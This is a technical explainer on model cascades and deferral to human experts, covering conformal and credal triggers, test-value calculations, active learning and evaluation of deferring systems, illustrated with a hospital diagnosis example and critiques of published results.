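With two models and 90% coverage for each, the chance that the cascade settles on a single wrong answer is at most 20%. Each model's sets can omit the right answer on 10% of all questions, and those failures could all be among the questions it settles. If each model settled half the questions, for example, it could be wrong on a fifth of them. The limit falls to 10% if each model also has at least 90% coverage on the questions it settles, which Dou and colleagues assume but do not prove. A cautious user can get the same limit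 without this assumption by setting each model's coverage to 95%.

They tested pairs of models from four families on 18 collections of multiple-choice questions, 72 combinations in all. With a coverage target of 90%, the answer sets omitted the right answer on at most 13.8% of questions in any combination. But high coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy. On one collection of exam questions, the Phi models' sets always included the right answer, yet the cascade was right only 45.7% of the time. The small model's sets were too large to settle any questions, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the best guess that the cascade returns when the last set is also too large.

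### Savings and failures of the conformal cascade

Dou and colleagues set the small model's cost at 1 and the larger one's at 2.7. They mention a saving of 43%, but this is an illustration that assumes the small model settles 80% of questions. Their results for 90% coverage and a limit of one answer vary widely:

- In 31 of the 72 combinations, the small model settled enough questions for the cascade to cost less than the larger model alone. The saving was nearly 60% for the Llama models on a reading test.
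- In 8, it settled some questions but too few to save money. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Llama cascade cost 2.86 and was 75.1% accurate, while the larger model alone cost 2.70 and was 74.8% accurate.
- In the remaining 33, it settled none, so the cascade cost 37% more than the larger model alone.

If the larger model cost ten times as much as the small one, the middle group would save money too, but the last group still would not.

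A small model can suddenly stop settling questions. If the right answer is missing from all 16 replies on more than about 10% of calibration questions, the threshold for 90% coverage rises to 1. Every set then includes every possible answer, even those the model never gave. Raising the limit on set size can reduce the cost, but it can also reduce accuracy. On MMLU, a limit of three lowered the Llama cascade's cost to 1.34 and reduced its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Dou and colleagues recommend using the larger model alone if the small one settles too few calibration questions.

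They also report that their cascade was more accurate than the best of 12 simpler settings in 49 combinations and less accurate in 17. They used the test questions to choose both the cascade's settings and the best simpler setting, so a user who had to choose in advance might not see the same advantage.

Their explanation of the differences is also doubtful. When every question goes to the larger model, they attribute gains on hard questions to the prediction set removing unlikely answers. They also blame choosing from the set for the Phi cascade's result on the exam questions, where the larger model alone was right 51.0% of the time. But the most frequent answer always has the lowest score, so it is in every set that isn't empty. Choosing the most frequent answer from the set should therefore give the same result as a majority vote, apart from ties. Something else, such as how the programs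 handle ties or unreadable replies, must account for the differences.

### Using undominated labels instead

A cascade could also use a credal classifier as its small model. The classifier would settle a case if only one label was undominated and pass it to the larger model otherwise. It would pass on the split case and settle the unanimous one as A.

This trigger suits a larger model better than a human expert, because a larger model given the same scan can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A conformal cascade could send both cases to the larger model, but with a credal classifier the hospital could send only the split case there and either refer the unanimous one to a doctor or order another test.

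The hospital would lose the conformal guarantee, however, so nothing would limit how often the cascade settles on a wrong label.

An ensemble also makes the first stage more expensive. Five small networks that cost 1 each would together cost more than a larger model that costs 2.7, so the cascade could never save money. If the larger model cost 10, the ensemble would have to settle more than half the cases to save money, while a single network would have to settle more than a tenth. Credal methods that need only one network would avoid this problem.

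A doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), describes a way to build credal sets that could restore part of the guarantee. The designer runs both models on a collection of cases, which need no labels, and measures how far apart their distributions are on each one. The designer then uses a conformal calculation to find a distance large enough to cover 90% of cases. For a new case, the credal set contains every distribution within that distance of the small model's, so it includes the larger model's distribution at least 90% of the time.

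If one label dominates all the others in such a set, the larger model would choose it too, as long as the larger model's distribution is in the set. A cascade in which the small model settled only these cases would therefore disagree with the larger model on at most 10% of all cases. This limit applies only to agreement with the larger model, which may itself be wrong. Huang tested the credal sets but not such a cascade. On photographs from three classes, coverage stayed close to 90% for small models with accuracies from 70% to 90%. The weaker models had larger credal sets, so they would probably settle fewer cases.

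### Training or calibrating the small model

Another approach keeps the confidence threshold but improves the confidence behind it. Gatekeeper, a training method that Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) describe in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, teaches a small model to be unsure when it is wrong. After ordinary training, the small model trains further on a loss with two parts:

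*w* × (usual loss on cases it gets right) + (1 − *w*) × (distance from equal probabilities on cases it gets wrong)

The first part rewards confidence in correct answers. The second makes the probabilities more equal when the answer is wrong, so that the case falls below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues adjust each model's confidence without changing its weights. They divide the model's internal scores by a single number, chosen on labelled cases so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. The cascade then uses the small model's answer if that model's confidence is at least as high as the larger model's overall accuracy. Otherwise, it runs the larger model. It then combines the two answers only if, on labelled cases where the small model was more confident, using the small model's answer would have corrected more errors than it introduced.

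| | Small model alone | Larger model alone | Cascade | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, 10 classes of photograph | 75.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 51% |
| Gatekeeper, 100 classes of photograph | 35.7% | 77.1% | 74.4% | 79% |
| Calibrated cascade, six sets of questions | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 53% |
| Calibrated cascade, ImageNet | 70.9% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is better. The calibrated cascade beat the larger model on the questions partly because the two models made different mistakes. Running both models on every question and combining their answers was slightly more accurate than the cascade, at 70.8%, but cost 34.00 instead of 21.73.

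Gatekeeper needs more tuning than calibration, which requires only one number per model, so calibration is easier to try first. The Gatekeeper results in the table use a *w* of 0.9. With a *w* of 0.1, accuracy on the ten-class photographs was 58.4%, well below that of the small model alone.

Mitra and colleagues also report that Gatekeeper reduced carbon emissions tenfold on the 100-class photographs. That can't be right if the cascade sent 79% of them to the larger model, because the cascade would then have used at least 79% of the larger model's energy. They even report lower emissions for the cascade than for the small model alone, although the cascade runs the small model on every photograph.

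### Guaranteeing agreement with a model in the cloud

A phone or sensor may have room for only a small model but be able to call a larger one on a remote server. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a cascade for this situation, and the cascade also appears in Huang's thesis. Both models produce prediction sets. The device's set is good enough if the larger model gives the labels in it a combined probability of at least a chosen level, such as 80%. If the device returns {A, B} and the larger model gives A 50%, B 35% and C 15%, the set passes because A and B total 85%.

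The device can't check this without calling the larger model. The designer therefore runs both models on reference cases in advance and trains a simple predictor of the larger model's verdict. When a batch of new cases arrives, the system ranks them together with the reference cases and removes the least promising ones until few enough of the remaining sets are likely to fail. It estimates the share that will fail as

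[new cases / (reference cases + 1)] × [(failing reference cases left + 1) / new cases left]

Suppose there are 100 new cases and 500 reference cases. If 60 new cases and 74 failing reference cases are left, the estimated failure rate is 100/501 × 75/60, or just under 25%. If the user accepts a failure rate of 25%, the device handles those 60 cases and sends the other 40 to the server.

Huang and colleagues prove that the average failure rate stays within the chosen limit if the new cases resemble the reference cases. They tested the method on photographs, radio signals and questions about telecommunications. On the first two tasks, the small models were overconfident, and the failure rate with an ordinary confidence threshold exceeded the limit. On the questions, the threshold kept failures within the limit but sent too many cases to the server. With a 25% limit, the new method cut deferrals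 by about 60%, but its prediction sets were about 20% larger. Some of that improvement may be due to a weak baseline, because the researchers set the confidence threshold at 75% to match the target instead of tuning it on data.

The guarantee assumes that the larger model's probabilities are correct. If the larger model is confidently wrong, the device's set can pass the test and still omit the right label. The method also needs a batch of cases, so it would suit a laboratory that processes scans overnight better than a clinic that sees one patient at a time. Huang's thesis leaves a version for cases that arrive one by one to future work.

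### Noisy and gradually worsening images

Cascades that work well on clean inputs can fail on degraded ones. Mitra and colleagues trained Gatekeeper cascades on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, keeping the confidence threshold at 0.7. The heaviest noise reduced accuracy from 92.2% to about 38% with ten classes, and from 74.4% to about 10% with 100 classes. Weather effects reduced accuracy much less.

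With ten classes, the main problem was that the small model no longer passed on the right photographs. Under mild noise, it classified about 67% of photographs correctly and the larger model about 84%, so deferral could still have helped. But the cascade's score for choosing which photographs to defer, where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal, fell from 0.69 to 0.35 under noise. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points. With 100 classes and heavy noise, the larger model was nearly as inaccurate as the small one, so better deferral would hardly have helped.

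Another test used sequences of 30 images that got steadily worse, as a camera's pictures might when its lens gets dirty. The small model became less accurate but deferred fewer images to the larger one. With ten classes, the deferral rate fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. The predictions also changed less often from one image to the next, which could mislead an operator into thinking the system had become more reliable.

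A conformal cascade might not avoid these failures, because its guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. An ensemble might do better if its members disagreed more as the images got worse. In Wundram and Baumgartner's tests on noisy eye photographs, the two methods that still worked sampled many plausible sets of network weights, which is indirect evidence for a credal trigger. When both models fail, the case still needs a person or a better image.

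### Adding the expert as a last stage

The hospital can use both the larger model and the specialist. Suppose the larger model decides 70% of cases like the split one, with an error rate of 8%, and passes the rest to the specialist. These are the hardest cases, and the specialist gets 35% of them wrong. The consultation fee is still 0.10.

| | Cost per case |
|---|---|
| Larger model's fee on every case | 0.010 |
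| Errors on the 70% it settles (0.70 × 0.08) | 0.056 |
| Specialist's errors and fees on the other 30% (0.30 × 0.45) | 0.135 |
| Total | 0.201 |

This is 0.029 less than using the larger model alone and 0.049 less than sending every case to the specialist. At £2,000 per error, the savings are £58 and £98 per case.

Using the specialist's usual error rate of 15% would give a total of 0.141, which is far too optimistic. As before, the rate has to come from cases like those the specialist would receive, because some of the scans that confuse the larger model are also hard for people.

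Deferring these cases to the specialist is still worthwhile because the larger model would do even worse on them. It is wrong on 22% of cases overall and 8% of the easier ones, which implies that it would be wrong on about 55% of the rest. The specialist's errors and fee together come to 0.45 per case, compared with about 0.55 for the larger model's errors. Because of the fee, the hospital should accept the larger model's answers instead if the specialist would be wrong on more than 45% of these cases.

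Falling model prices change these thresholds more when errors cost less. If the larger model's fee dropped from 0.01 to 0.001, the total would fall only from 0.201 to 0.192, since errors and the specialist's time account for nearly all of it. But suppose a company sorts messages, an error costs it 10p and a call to a larger model costs 2p, a fee of 0.20. If the larger model is wrong 22% of the time, the small model should keep any message it is at least 58% sure about. A tenfold price cut would raise that threshold to 76%, so the company should then pass on many more messages.

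The small model may also stop being worth running if the larger model gets cheaper. If the larger model's price falls from 10 times the small model's price to 2.7 times, and the small model's price stays the same, the share of cases the small model must settle to save money rises from 10% to 37%. If both prices fall by the same proportion, that share doesn't change.

Better models at the same price could also reduce the need for the specialist. If a new model were wrong on fewer than 45% of the hardest cases, its answers would cost the hospital less than the specialist's.

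## Gathering more information or more training data

A hospital that can't decide between A and B from a scan can measure something else about the patient, or label more scans and retrain the classifier. A new measurement can reduce both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about this patient, while more labelled scans can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, mostly for later patients.

### What a further test is worth

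The value of a test is the expected loss of the best decision without it minus the expected loss of the best decision with it. A credal set gives a range of values, one for each distribution in the set.

Suppose a blood test is positive in 90% of patients with A, 10% of those with B and 50% of those with C. To update a member of the split ensemble, the hospital multiplies each label's probability by the chance of the observed result given that label, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to one.

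| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C after a positive result | 0.83, 0.07, 0.09 | 0.77, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.09, 0.10 |
| A, B, C after a negative result | 0.11, 0.78, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.84, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.81, 0.10 |
| Lowest expected loss without the test | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Expected loss with the test | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Value of the test | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

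A is the only undominated label after a positive result, and B is the only one after a negative result. The expected loss is the same for every member because A and B always have a combined probability of 0.90 and the test correctly distinguishes them 90% of the time. The diagnosis is therefore right in 81% of cases, though the hospital still misdiagnoses every patient with C.

If the test costs £160, or 0.08 on the scale where an error costs 1, the total cost is 0.27. This is far less than the cost of committing to A or B from the scan alone, but slightly more than the specialist's 0.25 or the larger model's 0.23. A fee below 0.06 would make the test cheaper overall than the specialist, and a fee below 0.04 would also make it cheaper than the larger model.

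If the fee is below 0.29, testing costs less than committing to a label under every distribution in the credal set. If the fee is above 0.36, the hospital would do better to toss a coin between A and B, which costs 0.55, than to test. Between 0.29 and 0.36, whether testing is better depends on which distribution is right.

The hospital doesn't need exact figures for the test either. Suppose it knows only that the test points to the right label for between 70% and 90% of patients with A or B. Even at 70%, the expected loss is 0.37 and the total cost is 0.45, still below 0.48, the lowest cost of committing.

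For the unanimous ensemble, the same test reduces the expected loss from 0.54 to 0.19, a reduction of 0.35. Testing only when the prediction is indeterminate would miss this case, just as deferring only then would.

### Deciding when to stop testing

When several tests are available, the hospital can order one, look at the result and then decide whether to order another. Researchers call this sequential feature acquisition. At each point, the lowest achievable cost is the smaller of two quantities:

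- the expected loss from the best decision available now
- the lowest value, over the remaining tests, of the test's fee plus the average cost of continuing after its result

The hospital should stop when the first quantity is no larger than the second. With a credal set, it can make this comparison under every distribution in the set. If the distributions give different answers, it needs a further rule, such as the worst-case rule.

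Suppose the blood test has come back and the hospital could repeat it for another 0.08, with errors independent of the first test's. A repeat helps only if it could change the diagnosis. Under member 3 it never could, because a positive result followed by a negative one leaves A and B equally likely. Under the other members, a contradictory second result could change the diagnosis in some cases, but this would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.03, which is less than 0.08. The hospital should therefore neither repeat the test nor, assuming the specialist's accuracy is still 85%, call the specialist. The leading label now has a probability of at least 0.77, and the hospital should ask the specialist only when that probability is below 0.75.

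The full calculation is slow because it must cover every sequence of tests and results. A common shortcut looks only one test ahead and stops if no single test is worth its fee. This can fail badly when tests are informative only in combination. Suppose two blood markers are each high in half of the patients with each disease. In patients with disease A, the markers are both high or both low; in those with B, exactly one is high; and in those with C, the two are unrelated.

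Neither marker is informative on its own, so under the shortcut neither is ordered. Together they separate A from B perfectly, so only the 10% of patients with C are misdiagnosed. If each marker costs 0.05, the total cost, including misdiagnoses, is 0.20, which is less than for the specialist or the larger model. Real markers are rarely this extreme, but doctors often have to interpret one hormone level in light of another.

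The obvious remedy is to evaluate tests in groups, but ten tests can form 1,023 groups and twenty can form more than a million. *Value of Information Lattice* (2014) uses probabilistic independence to make choosing groups more manageable. For example, if a marker adds no information about the diagnosis once the hospital knows the result of another test, adding the marker to a group that contains that test can't make the group more valuable.

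*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) covers methods ranging from decision trees that account for test costs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what to measure next. Some methods are designed to look more than one test ahead. Any method that learns from hospital records has to deal with missing results, because doctors order tests selectively and a record can't show what a test would have found in a patient who never had it.

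### When more labels would change the response

Labelling more scans like the one the members disagree on could show whether A or B is more likely. But a hospital that can ask the specialist for 0.25 would do so whichever member is right, so the extra labels would save nothing in these cases unless they taught the network to recognise a pattern it had missed.

The labels are worth more if only the generalist is available, at a cost of 0.52 per case. If the hospital learned that member 1 was right, it would commit to A at a cost of 0.50 and save 0.02 per case, or £40. If member 2 was right, it would commit to B and save £80. If member 3 was right, it would keep asking the generalist and save nothing.

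These savings have to cover the cost of labelling. If member 1 is right, the hospital would typically need to label about 340 similar scans before a 95% confidence interval for A's lead over B excluded zero. At £200 per label, that would cost £68,000, and at a saving of £40 per case, the hospital would need 1,700 more cases like this one to recover it. The network may need fewer labels than this because it can also learn from scans that are only loosely similar, but for rare kinds of case the hospital could still take years to recover the cost.

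### Choosing which cases to label

Active learning is meant to reduce this cost by selecting the most informative cases to label. The usual version is uncertainty sampling. The program starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones. An expert labels the case with the least certain prediction, the program is retrained, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. Standard measures of uncertainty use a single probability distribution. With two possible labels, they all rate the case whose probabilities are closest to 50% as the most uncertain.

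Choosing which cases to label by predicted probability alone ignores the reason for the uncertainty. A probability of 50% might come from two similar training cases with different labels or from two hundred cases split evenly, and one more label would teach the program far more in the first situation.

*Active learning by the naive credal classifier* (Antonucci, Corani and Bernaschina, 2012) uses credal sets to choose which cases to label. When there are two possible labels, it scores each case by how close either label comes to dominating the other. Each label has a lowest ratio of its probability to the other label's within the credal set, and the score is the larger of these two ratios. A score above 1 means that one label dominates. The program selects the case with the lowest score for labelling.

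Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, proposed choosing cases by epistemic uncertainty alone. They give every possible model a plausibility, which is the probability it assigns to the training data divided by the probability the best model assigns. A label's support is then the highest value, over all models, of the smaller of these two numbers:

- the model's plausibility
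- twice the probability the model gives the label, minus 1

Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two labels' support values, so it is high when plausible models strongly favour opposite labels. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger support value.

Suppose the program predicts a label's probability from the labels of similar training cases. With one similar case for each label, the best estimate is 50%, but a model that assigns a probability of 81% has a plausibility of 0.62. Since 2 × 0.81 − 1 is also 0.62, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.62. It falls to 0.33 with ten similar cases for each label and to 0.14 with a hundred. Standard uncertainty sampling would treat all three as equally uncertain.

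The two scores are easier to compare if a model is either in or out of the credal set. The table gives the range of probabilities for one of two labels.

| Range of probabilities | Antonucci and colleagues' ratio (lowest chosen first) | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 70% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 45% to 55% | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Exactly 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
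| 60% to 80% | 1.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

Both scores put the widest range first. Epistemic uncertainty is zero unless the range extends to both sides of 50%, so on this measure only indeterminate predictions are worth labelling. The ratio also gives some weight to closeness to 50%, so it ranks a known coin toss above a range of 60% to 80%. In *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) used each score to rank every range with whole-percentage endpoints. The ratio's ranking correlated strongly with the ranking by epistemic uncertainty (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all with the ranking by aleatoric uncertainty.

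### Small gains in early experiments

Antonucci and colleagues tested two credal methods against active learning with ordinary naive Bayes and described the results as comparable or slightly superior.

The 2019 study used eight public data sets, each with two possible labels and between 197 and 1,372 cases, on subjects such as Parkinson's disease and forged banknotes. It tested two kinds of classifier, one that predicted from nearby training cases and one that was a decision tree. With each, the program started with a tenth of the cases labelled and could request labels for another 30%. For both classifiers, choosing cases by epistemic uncertainty gave the highest accuracy and choosing by aleatoric uncertainty the lowest, with standard uncertainty sampling and random choice in between. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the gains over standard sampling were not huge, but quite consistent.

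The advantage disappeared with logistic regression, which can only separate the labels with a straight boundary. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the boundary in such a simple model settles quickly, leaving little epistemic uncertainty to guide the choice.

The 2021 study added two larger data sets and averaged its results over 1,000 repetitions. It also included the credal ratio, which did about as well as epistemic uncertainty with the classifier based on nearby cases. With logistic regression, epistemic, aleatoric and standard sampling performed about equally well, and all beat random choice.

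### Conflicting results with neural networks

More recent results conflict on whether epistemic uncertainty is the right measure for choosing training data. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that a measure of epistemic uncertainty based on counting errors consistently beat other measures in active learning. Hofman and colleagues, who compared many more methods in 2026, found that total uncertainty usually did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty.

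The 2026 experiments used two tabular datasets and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each program started with 1,000 labelled cases and requested 1,000 more in each of nine or ten rounds. The score in the table summarises performance over the whole labelling process, and higher is better. Margin sampling chooses cases where the two most probable labels are closest in probability. The credal wrapper builds probability intervals from a set of predictions.

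| | Tabular data, first collection | Tabular data, second collection | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Ordinary ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Ordinary ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Credal wrapper, epistemic uncertainty | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
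| Credal wrapper, total uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.858 | 0.835 |

On the second tabular collection, a single network with randomly chosen cases beat every ensemble and every credal method. The method based on relative likelihood, which trains its members to disagree, scored only 0.480 with epistemic uncertainty. Margin sampling with a single network and a method meant to improve its calibration gave the best results on both tabular collections, although this combination does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

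Ensembles did better on the photographs, but mainly because they were better classifiers. Even when cases were chosen at random, they roughly matched a single network that used margin sampling.

Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between labels, where an extra label is especially useful. This may also explain the 2025 result. The error-based measure takes the probability each member gives its own top label, subtracts the probability that member gives the averaged ensemble's top label, and averages the differences. For the split ensemble, whose averaged top label is B, the differences are 0.10, 0 and 0, so the measure is 0.033. The measure is zero whenever all members have the same top label, so it also directs labelling towards boundaries. The 2026 comparison did not try this measure for active learning, so the two papers don't directly contradict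 each other.

Other measures of epistemic uncertainty don't depend on boundaries. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* uses half the largest distance between any two distributions in the credal set, where distance is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of labels. Members 1 and 2 of the split ensemble are 0.12 apart, so the measure is 0.06. It would also be 0.06 if A ranged from 80% to 92% and B from 8% to 20%, although more labels would be unlikely to change that prediction. The paper's measure of total uncertainty, 1 minus the highest lower probability of any label, is 0.60 for the split ensemble and 0.20 for the second case. The paper's experiments tested how well the measures select cases to reject, so they don't show which would be better for choosing cases to label.

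The older experiments may have favoured epistemic uncertainty because they began with far fewer labels (about 20 to 460 when the program started with a tenth of the data), which left more uncertainty for new labels to reduce. Requesting 1,000 cases at once could also waste labels on near-duplicates. A hospital can test the methods on its own data by hiding the labels of old cases and revealing them as each method requests them. The comparison should include random choice and margin sampling, which take little compute and don't need an ensemble.

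### When new evidence widens a credal set

More data usually narrows a credal set, but not always. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab et al., 2025) describes a scientist who wants to know the distribution of insulin levels in Germany. The scientist has data from several hospitals but doesn't know how representative each one is, and can take the convex hull of the hospitals' distributions as the credal set. Adding a hospital, like adding a member to an ensemble, can enlarge this set but never shrink it.

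For example, suppose data from two hospitals give labels A, B and C probabilities of (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) for a scan type. A is the only undominated label. If a third hospital's data give (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), the prediction becomes {A, B}, and the system starts to defer cases it used to settle. This may be an improvement, because the earlier agreement could have been a coincidence. But the disagreement could also arise because the third hospital uses a different scanner or records its diagnoses differently.

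Chau and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether a new data source fits the existing ones. The test uses part of the data to find the mixture of existing sources closest to the new source, and the rest to check whether the two still differ. Splitting the data into fixed halves can produce too many false alarms. If the test finds a difference, the hospital should look for the cause before adding the source.

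A credal set can also widen when the hospital looks at a new result for a single patient, which is called dilation. Suppose the unanimous ensemble's patient is tested for a newly discovered marker, and nobody knows whether the marker is more common in A or B. The test is positive in an unknown share of patients with A, somewhere between 30% and 70%, negative in the same share of patients with B, and positive in half of those with C. Before the test, A had a probability of exactly 46%. After either a positive or a negative result, its probability is anywhere from 28% to 64%, so the determinate prediction of A becomes {A, B}.

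A hospital that applied the worst-case rule after seeing the result would face a possible loss of 0.72 from committing to A, compared with 0.54 before the test. It would seem better off refusing a free test, even though it could take the test and ignore the result. The hospital can avoid this problem by comparing complete plans before it sees the result. Diagnosing A whatever the result has an expected loss of 0.54 under every distribution. Diagnosing A after a positive result and B after a negative one has an expected loss between 0.37 and 0.73. Under the worst-case rule, the hospital therefore ignores the marker until records of old patients show which disease it indicates.

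Missing results can have a similar effect. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) describes a cautious approach in which one label dominates another only if it would do so whatever the missing values are. Suppose the patient about whom the ensemble was unanimous has had the original blood test, but the result is missing. A positive result would favour A and a negative one B, so the cautious prediction is {A, B}, although the scan alone gave A. This caution makes sense if the reason the result is missing might be related to the diagnosis. If a technician just dropped the sample, the hospital can ignore the test and keep its original prediction.

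Some credal sets never narrow. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss the extreme case, a set that contains every possible prior. In the earlier marble example, with 43 blue in 100 draws, a prior worth a million imaginary draws could still put the chance of blue at almost 0% or almost 100%. More real draws wouldn't help, because the set also contains stronger priors. The designer has to exclude the most extreme priors, and any exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

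### The bias from labelling only deferred cases

When a system defers a case to an expert, the expert's answer can become a new training label at no extra cost. But the deferred cases are not typical. If a hospital retrains its classifier only on them, the classifier may learn patterns that don't hold for its patients in general.

A naive Bayes example from the 2021 study can be put in medical terms. Suppose 30% of people are ill. One symptom occurs in 40% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, and a second occurs in 80% and 40%, respectively. Someone with both symptoms has a 63% chance of being ill, while someone with only the second has a 40% chance.

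The second group is closest to an even split, so uncertainty sampling eventually keeps selecting it for labeling. This distorts the classifier's estimates of how common the illness is and how often each symptom occurs. In the end, the classifier estimates that people with both symptoms have only a 45% chance of being ill and wrongly classifies them as healthy. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such bias can affect any learning algorithm but seems especially strong for naive Bayes.

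A flexible neural network may be less affected by which cases are labelled, because it estimates the label's probability directly from the features. Labelling more cases of one kind doesn't by itself change how often those cases have each label. However, doctors may also select cases for review because of something the model can't see, such as a patient looking unwell. The labelled patients are then sicker than others with identical scans, and even a flexible network will overestimate the probability of disease.

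The hospital can correct for this by also labelling a random sample of the cases the classifier keeps. Suppose it defers 200 of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and keeps 800, of whom 40 have it. The true rate is 14%, but the rate among the deferred cases is 50%. If the hospital labels 80 of the kept cases at random, it should find about 4 with the disease. Counting each of these 80 patients ten times gives about 140 cases of disease in 1,000 patients, which matches the true rate. Pooling the 280 labelled patients without this weighting would give about 37%.

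The correction is noisy because each patient in the sample represents ten patients. If the sample happened to include 2 or 6 patients with the disease instead of 4, the estimated rate would be 12% or 16%. A larger sample would reduce the noise but would require labelling more cases that the classifier may have been handling well.

Labelling randomly chosen cases doesn't fix wrong labels, which are likely to be more common among deferred cases, so the hospital should still take the true label from a biopsy or a later outcome where it can.

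## Testing the system before release and watching it in use

A hospital that has chosen a classifier, a deferral rule and a specialist still has to find out how well the three work together. It can't work this out from their separate accuracy figures, because the deferral rule changes which cases the classifier and the specialist each handle.

### Measuring the whole system

The main measure is the accuracy of the whole system at each deferral rate. Soen and colleagues calculate it by sorting the test cases by deferral score and passing more and more of them to the expert in that order. The resulting curve is more useful than a single figure because one rule may be best when the hospital can review 5% of cases and another when it can review 30%. The hospital should also record the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps, the specialists' accuracy on the deferred ones, the specialists'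 workload and how long deferred patients wait.

A common mistake is to estimate the specialist's accuracy on deferred cases from their overall accuracy, even though deferred cases are usually harder. Suppose the classifier keeps 80% of cases and is right on 96% of them, while the specialist is right on 90% of all cases but only 70% of the deferred ones. The classifier would have been right on 60% of the deferred cases.

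| Who decides the deferred 20% | Accuracy on kept cases | Accuracy on deferred cases | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, judged by overall record | 96% | 90% | 94.8% |
| Specialist, judged on these cases | 96% | 70% | 90.8% |
| Classifier | 96% | 60% | 88.8% |

The gain predicted from the specialist's overall record is six percentage points, but the real gain is two. The record is still correct, since a specialist who is right on 95% of the kept cases and 70% of the deferred ones is right on 90% overall.

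Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* that the gain over the model alone equals the deferral rate multiplied by the expert's advantage on the deferred cases. In the example, the gain is 20% of 10 points, or 2 points. They argue for reporting the advantage itself, because a low deferral rate can make a large advantage look trivial. When their best system for the CIFAR-10H photographs deferred 10% of them, people were 26.5 points more accurate than the model on the deferred photographs, but overall accuracy rose by less than three points.

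People don't always do better than the model. On galaxy images, even the most accurate of the seven systems that Palomba and colleagues tested brought no clear gain. When it deferred more than 30% of the images, people did worse than the model on those images.

Results can also differ between groups of patients. With 20% of chest X-rays deferred, the experts' advantage was 26 points for men, but the smaller advantage for women was not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefited men and not women. Their result doesn't establish this, because a real benefit for women could also have missed significance. Only a direct test of the difference between the groups would show whether the benefit differed. The result is still a good reason to report each group separately.

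Small tests often can't detect the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the specialist's 10-point advantage in the example, a hospital would need about 360 deferred cases with known diagnoses, assuming the specialist and the classifier make mistakes independently. If 20% of cases are deferred, the test would need about 1,800 cases in total.

### Baselines

The system's accuracy means little without others to compare it with, measured on the same cases. For the example, they would be as follows.

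| | Accuracy | Share of cases the specialist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.8% | 0% |
| Specialist alone | 90.0% | 100% |
| Random deferral | 89.0% | 20% |
| The hospital's deferral rule | 90.8% | 20% |
| Perfect deferral rule | 97.4% | 9% |

When cases are deferred at random, accuracy moves in a straight line from the classifier's to the specialist's as more are deferred, so a rule that falls below the line is deferring the wrong cases. The perfect rule defers a case only when the classifier is wrong and the specialist is right. Its accuracy depends on how often both are wrong about the same patient, and the table assumes that their mistakes are independent within the kept cases and within the deferred ones. A better rule could raise accuracy from 90.8% to as much as 97.4% without any improvement in the classifier or the specialist.

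The hospital should also test a plain confidence threshold that defers the same number of cases. If the threshold reached 90.6% and a trained rule reached 90.8%, the gain would hardly justify collecting the specialist's answers to thousands of old cases.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports most of these baselines for a system that detects animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. On the images used to choose the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, while a perfect deferral rule would have been right 99.4% of the time. The chosen rule defers about 1% of images. On the test images, the model was right on 97.8% of those not deferred but only 57.7% of the 1,297 deferred.

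If people were right on 96.1% of the deferred images, they would correct about 500 more than they spoiled. But when Bondi and colleagues gave 80 of these images to people recruited online, the recruits were right on about 60%, after adjusting for how often the model is right on deferred images. At that rate, the net gain would be only about 25 images. The recruits may have been less skilled than the original volunteers, so the true gain could be higher, but the example shows that people's overall accuracy can be a badly misleading guide to their accuracy on deferred images.

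### Workload and delay

The deferral rate is an imperfect measure of work because hard cases take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would reduce the time people spend on a month's images from 302 hours to 3. They get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for each of 109,000 images, but they also say that easy images take about one second. If so, reviewing every image would take about 33 hours, and the system would save about 30 hours a month instead of 300.

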